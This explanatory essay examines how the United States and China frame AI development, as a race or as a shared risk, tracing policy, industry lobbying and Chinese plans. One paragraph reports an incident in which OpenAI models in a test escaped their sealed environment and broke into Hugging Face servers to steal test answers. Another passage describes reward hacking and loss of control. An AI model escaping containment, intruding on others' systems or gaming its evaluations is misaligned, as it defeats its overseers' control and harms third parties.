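# How the United States and China Describe Their AI Competition, and Whether Shared Risk Can Support Cooperation

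## What are the race frame and the shared-risk frame?

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people commonly describe this work in two ways. American officials, companies and journalists often call it a race that one country will win and the other will lose. Some officials and researchers in both countries instead describe a shared risk, because advanced AI could harm both Americans and Chinese and neither government can remove that danger alone. People who accept the race frame tend to favour speed, while those who accept the shared-risk frame tend to favour safeguards, testing and talks with the other side.

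### What a frame is

Scholars of communication call a description of this kind a frame. They usually cite the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which is that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War. Reporters singled out foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the solution.

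What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the researchers described the certain result as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. When they described the same result as 400 deaths, 22 per cent chose it.

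Two people can agree on every fact about a Chinese AI model and still frame it differently. A frame as a whole is neither true nor false, though it can fit the facts well or badly. People with different frames can also support the same policy. For example, some defenders of export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods abroad, want to keep America ahead in AI, while others want to keep dangerous technology from spreading.

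A frame is harder to distinguish from a narrative. A narrative is a story, with characters, an order of events and an expected ending. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains one, in which America won the space race and must now win the AI race too. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote that passage in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and object that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, while AI competition has no such endpoint. But a speaker can frame AI as a race without telling a story, just by using the word "race". Entman notes that once a term is widely accepted, people who use another may lose credibility or be misunderstood. Many writers on AI use "race narrative" and "race frame" interchangeably.

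### The two frames side by side

The race frame describes AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins and the other loses. The shared-risk frame describes advanced AI as a source of harm to both countries that neither can remove alone. The table compares the two frames on four questions similar to Entman's, with "what is at stake" replacing moral judgement. It presents the race frame from Washington's perspective.

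| | Race frame | Shared-risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The United States may fall behind China in AI | Advanced AI may cause harm that no country can prevent alone |
| Who or what causes it? | China's progress, and rules at home that slow American developers | Systems that developers cannot fully control, people who misuse them, and haste in both countries |
| What is at stake? | Military power, wealth and influence over standards | The safety of both populations and, in the gravest cases, human survival |
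| What should be done? | Speed up at home and hold the rival back | Build safeguards at home and agree on warnings, tests or limits with the rival |

### One event in both frames

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Moonshot promised to publish these numbers, called "weights", so that anyone with enough hardware could run and alter the model. Within a day Kimi K3 had replaced Claude Fable 5, the American company Anthropic's most advanced available model, at the top of a well-known ranking for front-end coding. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

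David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, put the release in the race frame the next day. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, in a post that Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He blamed America's shrinking lead on bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and he wanted to keep regulation light. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same frame and also saw a threat to American leadership, but he blamed Chinese firms. He accused them of theft through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations, which restrict exports to the firms named, were "on the table", as Thorbecke recounts in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*.

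Others saw a shared risk in the same release. A company cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them, and The Wire China pointed out that such releases could spread powerful capabilities to malicious actors anywhere, beyond Beijing's control. A columnist argued in Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* that users can also strip out a model's safeguards, which could make it a tool for hackers. But the columnist found Kimi K3 rather ordinary in use and thought that Chinese open models could not yet do much damage.

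That week, news also emerged of an accident at OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT. During an internal test, its models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) discussed the two events together. The escaped models ran on American chips in an American data centre, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them, and the accident had no obvious place in a debate about who was ahead.

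The frames also lead people to judge changes in a model's rank differently. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence in July and ninth by September, according to DT Next's *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. That is a large change to someone following a race but a small one to someone worried about misuse, because the fall in rank did not make the model weaker or harder to get.

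### Three versions of the race frame

People mean different things by an AI race. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied news articles that described AI as a competition, a category that included phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". Three versions of the race matter most for US–China relations, and they differ in what the losing side would lose.

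In the military version, the two countries compete for an advantage in war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race "and therefore speed wins" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). This kind of race has no natural end because each side keeps adding capabilities, as in earlier arms races, and a lead lasts only until the other side copies or counters it.

A race to AGI has a finish line, at least in theory. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If such systems could improve their own successors, progress might speed up sharply and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Some writers think the first country to get there could dominate the rest of the world, in which case coming second may be worth nothing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission,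 which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

The contest for markets and standards has lower stakes. According to the AI Action Plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. But market shares can change every year, and a company in second place still makes money. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having but compare it to a lead in any other competitive industry.

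Speakers switch between these versions, often within a paragraph, and the Action Plan's word "dominance" covers all of them. A longer list, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, has five races with China, including one to build AI into the economy and a "race to the bottom". The paper says the United States may have a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other four. It helps to ask which race a speaker means, because evidence for one is weak evidence for another. Strong Chinese sales of AI abroad, for instance, would not show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence.

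### Three kinds of shared risk

"Shared risk" is just as loose a term. One kind is accident or loss of control. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can see what a system does more easily than why it does it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could do enormous harm without any hostility, for example by using up resources that people need. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year whose author found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human existence or that it poses none. If the danger is real, both countries face it, whichever of them built the system.

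The risk that criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors will misuse AI doesn't depend on superintelligence. In October 2026 Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it did not want to release weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. China had just proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). An American company or official could have given much the same reasons. But much talk about misuse doesn't present it as a shared risk. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, presented it as a threat from outside when he warned that "hostile forces" could turn AI against the country's political system, and he cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as examples of what could help hackers,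 according to DT Next.

Military escalation is the third kind, and the danger comes from the relationship between the two countries. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways it could happen. AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, which might tempt a government to hand part of its nuclear decision-making to machines. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might believe it would win a war. One side might also fear that the other's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile launchers, which would cancel out its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues answer that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make a government quick to attack.

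### Securitisation and the security dilemma

Two ideas from the study of international relations recur in arguments about these frames. The first, securitisation, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which makes exceptional measures acceptable. Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other scholars developed the idea to explain how an ordinary political question becomes a security question, whether or not the threat is real. Vice President JD Vance gave an example when he said that Americans who paused AI development for safety's sake might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. In another remark that Arbel and Tokson quote, Hegseth drew the practical conclusion that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between an AI system's goals and human ones. People who warn of shared risk can securitise AI too. A government might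 claim the power to halt private research on the grounds that human survival is at stake. Its argument would have the same form as Hegseth's, but would appeal to everyone's survival rather than the nation's.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950. The dilemma is most severe when outsiders cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. AI arguably meets the first condition, since a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Arbel and Tokson think race talk can create a security dilemma where none existed, because each country reads the other's investment as a sign of aggressive intent, invests more, and then points to the result as proof that the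 race is real. The concept applies only when both states would settle for safety. If one wants to dominate the other, the other's fear is correct, and restraint will not ease the tension.

### Race talk as a risk in itself

The claim that talking about AI development as a race is itself dangerous goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written as governments were starting to announce national AI plans. The paper shared the best paper award at that year's main conference on AI, ethics and society.

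The lasting contribution of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" is its distinction between the risks of race rhetoric and the risks of an actual race. These risks include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher chance of conflict. If two countries really are racing, the dangers come from what they do, and changing the rhetoric will not help much unless their behaviour changes too. But the rhetoric can cause harm even without a race, because officials who wrongly believe they are in one may drop a safety rule to stay ahead of a rival that is not racing. The paper also says that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy, with China among the countries setting out to lead. It discusses potential risks and does not try to measure them.

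*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also held that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. It also told readers not to fear a robot uprising, so its shared risk was narrower than the one Rendall and colleagues describe seven years later. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of an American–Chinese race for global dominance largely "a fiction" in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

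### Holding both frames at once

The two frames are compatible, since a person can believe both that American and Chinese firms compete hard and that an AI accident could hurt both countries. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken by a rival, a worry that belongs to the race frame, among the dangers of racing. Moonshot announced its limits on hacking ability while presenting the new model as its most capable of that size. In his speech in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3 appeared, Chinese President Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open-source AI and called for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI secure. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents while they continued to compete.

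However, a speaker can mention a risk without adopting the shared-risk frame, and the remedy they propose usually shows which frame they are using. Entman distinguishes scattered facts that go against a frame from a real challenge to it, and warns that most audiences will miss the scattered facts. In the post about Kimi K3, Sacks allowed for "addressing risks in a targeted way" but still advised going faster.

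How easily the two frames fit together depends on the version of the race. Companies that compete for customers can accept common safety tests and still compete. A government convinced that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the others would find such tests much harder to accept, because it believes a few months' delay could leave it under another country's rule.

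## How do American officials and companies describe AI competition with China?

Since 2017, American officials and technology executives have mostly described AI competition with China as a race that the United States must win. The wording has changed much less than the policies it is used to support. President Joe Biden's administration cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while Donald Trump's has cited it as a reason to sell American AI as widely as possible and to cut regulation at home.

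### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans in technology and defence noticed at once. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", and considered the contest at least as consequential as the space race.

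The next year Congress used a defence bill to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members came from technology, business, universities and national security. It published its final report in March 2021. Its leaders wrote in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". A chapter of the report, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, urged the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". The commissioners wanted more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips.

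They wrote that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. They also warned that dramatic steps to cut ties could be costly for Americans.

In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed new controls on chip exports to China. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the thinking three weeks before. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named computing, including chips and AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most over the next decade. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but Sullivan said that in advanced logic and memory chips it "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".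 In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, the export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech a "transformational document".

The new controls restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from both American and foreign manufacturers. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that Washington could block sales by foreign companies because every high-end chip has some connection to the United States, through its design, its software or the tools that made it, and China had no substitutes of equal quality. Trump had spoken more harshly about China in his first term, but Gregory Allen, a technology analyst at CSIS, told Fortune (2022) that Biden's chip bans were much tougher than anything Trump had imposed.

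The controls came from seeing AI as a race, but it is less clear which race their designers had in mind. Transformer attributes them partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It also cites WIRED reporting that traced the key work to a few officials with links to Georgetown's CSET, including Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched risks to human existence at Oxford. But Sullivan's public argument was broader, covering economic growth and military modernisation. The controls also came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and senior officials became much more worried about AGI after that release. The race to AGI probably explains how the policy developed later better than it explains the original decision.

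### The race to AGI

After ChatGPT's release, three ideas spread among Washington policymakers: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain a lasting advantage. Anyone who accepted all three had a strong reason to slow China down, and restricting its access to chips was the obvious way to do it.

Two essays from 2024 brought the argument to a wider audience. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face a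 superior military. That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Washington set up a Manhattan Project-like programme devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

Biden did not go that far in public. In his farewell address in January 2025, he warned that AI could create new threats without safeguards and insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes. His advisers were blunter in private. Axios reported that month that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China. The same month, the administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have regulated access to AI computing power around the world. Its rules would have applied to allies as well as rivals, many of which objected.

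### A different way to win

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. On 21 January, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

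In July the White House published a full strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the title "Winning the Race". Much of it is a list of rules to remove. It told officials to ask businesses which federal regulations held AI back, review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden, and speed up permits for data centres. It also told them to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. Congress had just dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Vivek Chilukuri, an analyst quoted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), thought the administration was using funding to get a similar result.

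The plan proposed exporting America's "full AI technology stack", from chips to finished applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It described failing to meet these countries' demand as an "unforced error" that would drive them to rivals. Trump signed an order to promote such exports on the day the plan came out. In a speech that day, he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it, and that too much regulation would kill "the source of American genius". He also said that Biden "had a plan to lose the AI race", according to Fox News, though Biden's own officials had thought about the race constantly.

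Both administrations could say they were racing China because they defined winning differently. Withholding chips from China gives the United States more time if winning means reaching AGI first, but if it means making the products everyone uses, withholding chips loses sales and encourages Chinese competitors. Sacks preferred the second definition, and said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Phenomenal World (2025) offered a more commercial explanation, that American technology companies had earned what they could under the chip controls and were looking for customers abroad.

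The reversal was never complete. The same Action Plan described denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security, and proposed tracking the location of exported chips and adding new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. Sacks, one of its three signatories, has also argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to advanced models up to thirty days before release, but ruled out licensing.

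The government remained active in the AI industry even as it cut regulation. Data & Society (2026) found that the administration weakened environmental protections and tried to block state AI laws, while also reducing the financial risk of building data centres and opening foreign markets for American firms. Officials justified all of this with the phrase "unchallenged global technological dominance". Chilukuri pointed out that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that publicly calling for "dominance" conflicts with asking allies to build on American technology.

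### One phrase, both parties

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". The two senators wanted different laws, but neither questioned the idea of a race with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

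The president and his cabinet still used this language in 2026. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a June podcast, opened with recordings of three of them. Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot". Bessent called America an AI superpower and said China was second, substantially behind. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, said the administration often used the race to explain its push for more energy production and less regulation. In September Trump summarized the argument as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

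Earlier in 2026, Bessent wrote in a social media post quoted by Transformer that the "real threat to AI safety" was allowing any country but America to set the world's standard. By this argument, safety is another reason to win. Bessent later spoke of both the race and the risks that the two countries share.

### Who promotes the race frame?

"When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China and what it asked for each time. Lu, a journalist, presented much of the material in the Transformer article, drawing on testimony, advertisements, policy submissions, contracts, donations and officials' careers. The paper concludes that companies and investors used the race to seek three main things: export controls, military work and lighter regulation.

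The earliest regulatory case is from 2018, when senators summoned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of its users. Zuckerberg told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat" and that the United States would fall behind if it restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition. In 2016, while Facebook was hoping to enter the Chinese market, he had gone for a well-publicised jog around Tiananmen Square. He was still making the argument in August 2026, when he called for actions that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

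Defence companies used the race to argue for contracts. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States and that the country that brought new technology into warfare fastest would win. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI got a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But the Pentagon needed little persuading, since Defense Secretary Mark Esper had already cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

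In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran similar advertisements in 2025, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

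OpenAI has used the argument for longer than most. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. One proposal was to loosen copyright limits on the material companies use to train AI, which OpenAI would have wanted even without Chinese competition.

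In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Lu describes a different network around each administration. Matheny and other Biden officials had ties to research centres such as CSET and RAND. These centres received money from Open Philanthropy (since renamed), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and closely linked to Anthropic. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Several Trump advisers came from venture capital or Scale AI, and Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and other technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

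These cases are good evidence of who used the argument and what they wanted, but weaker evidence of what it achieved. A Pentagon budget can grow for many reasons, and nobody knows what Congress or the White House would have done if no company had mentioned China. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, another critical account, calls the supposed arms race a "critical asset" for American AI firms. That seems right whether or not the firms created the race.

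### Sincere belief and self-interest

Many people who talk about a race clearly mean it, and Lu accepts that some have legitimate concerns. Axios reported that Biden's advisers talked about the race more when they were speaking off the record, and were "unusually blunt", in the words reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This suggests that the race was not only a line for the public, although a conversation with a reporter is not completely private. Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, he started a hedge fund, now said to manage more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The essay may have been good advertising for the fund, but starting the fund is also consistent with believing his own forecasts.

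A company can profit from a claim that is true. Smoke alarm makers, for example, profit from the fear of fire, and fire is a real danger. But the company's interest makes its word weaker evidence. When Zuckerberg or Altman says that China is about to overtake America, listeners learn little, because both men have reasons to say so whether or not it is true. Determining whether the two countries are in fact racing requires evidence about what they are doing.

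Self-interest helps explain which policy a company supports. Anthropic, which builds models and competes with Chinese developers, wants tight chip controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls. These companies disagree about chip controls but all appeal to American leadership, so the commercial interest of any one of them can't be the whole reason the idea is so popular.

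People with no product to sell also see AI competition as a race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, and objects that neither is meaningfully regulated. Andreessen Horowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise.

### American dissenters

R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast that in the United States the race looks like "a rationalization of policy", a reason officials give after deciding what to do. He still saw some substance in the idea, and thought that both governments use it but that it is more deeply built into politics and economics in China. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, said on the same programme that the race "flattens everything".

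Other researchers object to the frame's effect on policy. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that a winner-takes-all view has taken over Washington, including most think tanks, and that it raises the danger of a conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment say officials in Washington keep asking them who is winning. They answer that "artificial intelligence is winning" and that neither country is ready for it.

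Elected politicians who dissent can be attacked for it. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Inside the Trump administration, disagreement has mostly been about what counts as winning. Krishnan, for example, rejects the race to imminent AGI but works for a president who promises to win the AI race. The companies in Lu's account likewise argue about how to win.

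Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, says it is an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. She was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. One Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

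## How do Chinese officials and state media describe it?

When speaking to foreigners, Chinese officials usually describe AI as a technology that all countries should share and govern together. They accuse Washington of turning it into a contest and rarely say that they are racing the United States themselves. In domestic plans, however, they also write about "fierce international competition" and freeing China from American technology. Chinese military writers are blunter, and for years they described the United States as the country China had to catch up with.

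### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's 2017 AI plan, which caused such alarm in Washington, was partly a response to two documents the White House had published the year before, a report on the future of AI and a national research strategy. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng writes in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* that many Chinese strategists took these as a sign that the Americans were making AI a national priority. Foreign analysts later noticed close similarities between the American documents and the Chinese plan. The State Council aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 and wanted to use AI in national defence, including military command. It made cooperation between military and civilian developers one of the plan's six main tasks.

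The government has since put more emphasis on getting people to use AI. Its AI+ initiative aims to spread the technology through science, industry, culture, public services and government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China's leaders care more about adoption than about AGI, which they have not made a national target.

In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The planners warn of "hegemony and power politics" and want China to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition", according to EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. They also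 use military metaphors, such as storming "heavily fortified positions". Chorzempa found the plan strikingly similar to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, except that the Americans mainly want to remove rules, while the Chinese want the state to organise chips, computing power and data so that the industry no longer depends on the United States.

Paul Triolo pointed out in the same forum that Chinese officials wrote the previous plan before most of the American chip controls. Self-reliance was an old goal, but the controls made it more urgent.

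Readers disagree about the new plan's tone. A commentator in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" on AI, given how well Chinese developers were doing. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed confidence. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials were still worried about falling too far behind.

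The plan encourages several kinds of AI research and then tells developers to "explore" paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that matters a great deal to Americans who believe in a race to AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) translates the phrase as AGI and calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention it. But in an internet forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant replied that Chinese AI plans had used the phrase since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" might be a better translation. That could mean a system that handles many kinds of task, with no suggestion that it matches people at all of them. "Explore" is also a weak verb in a plan that uses "accelerate" for so much else. The phrase is poor evidence that Beijing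 is racing to AGI, though it does show that Beijing has not ruled AGI out.

### What Chinese leaders tell other countries

In July 2025, a few days after the White House published "Winning the Race", Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The translation of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good". The plan calls for the United Nations to lead on global rules and for richer countries to help poorer ones use AI. China also proposed creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) that year.

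President Xi Jinping opened the next conference in person on 17 July 2026 and announced that WAICO had been established, with headquarters in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and promised 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. He said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, with no country playing solo. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, editor Johanna Costigan noted that American policymakers tend to dismiss such lines but are not the intended audience. Most governments have no leading AI company at home and worry about being left out.

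Officials promise to pursue "development and security" together, one of a few terms that recur in nearly every Chinese statement on AI. The Five-Year Plan includes this among its core principles. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so it covers a faulty model as well as a foreign hacker or a threat to Communist Party rule. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that State Security Minister Chen Yixin named six main risks from AI in a September 2026 essay, including one to the security of the political regime. Because the slogan covers so much, officials can use it both to promote AI and to regulate it.

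Officials also say that AI must stay "under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that "controllable" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. In Shanghai, Xi went further and spoke of preventing "loss of control", which Arcesati thinks probably meant AI systems going wrong. It was his first known use of the term specifically about AI. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal took human control to include preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the same way as Western safety researchers do.

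The idea of AI as a shared good supports a complaint about chip controls. If AI belongs to humanity, a country that withholds it harms everyone, especially the poor. Chinese writers call the controls American "hegemony" and the American case for them the "China AI threat". In June 2026 People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, called that case "old wine in a new bottle", a new version of older warnings about China. The newspaper had some evidence of a campaign. The journalist Taylor Lorenz had revealed that a group called Build American AI hired a marketing firm to pay influencers to praise American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat. But the article treated Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms took its data as part of the same smear, without saying whether the accusation was true.

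### How military authors write about America

Zeng studied less diplomatic writing. He searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, and found 140, published between 1988 and 2022. He reviewed all of them, more than 800,000 characters, and used software to count words and see which ones appeared next to "USA". The writers were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, and most worked for military institutes, universities and companies.

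Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, which was named more often than all other countries combined. The articles described America as both a rival and a model. Their writers had shown little interest in military AI before 2015, but several events then alarmed them. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which many of them understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat a top player of the board game Go, and the White House published its two AI documents. One writer warned that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University wrote that a country that fell behind in AI might never recover, because a war might not leave it time to catch up.

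A few authors urged caution, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who thought that adopting AI based on vague hopes could cause confusion and set back military reform. Most of the others wanted urgent action. Zeng concludes that Chinese strategists are as anxious as American ones, although the Americans fear losing their lead and the Chinese authors mostly wanted to narrow a gap. He thinks each side's response could contribute to a security dilemma.

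The articles were all public and do not give the army's official position. Zeng also notes that people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. The word counts show how much the articles focused on America, but any officer would study the world's strongest military, and AI was advancing so quickly in 2016 that Chinese interest would probably have grown anyway. The best evidence of American influence is that many of the articles gave specific American programmes as the reason for urgency.

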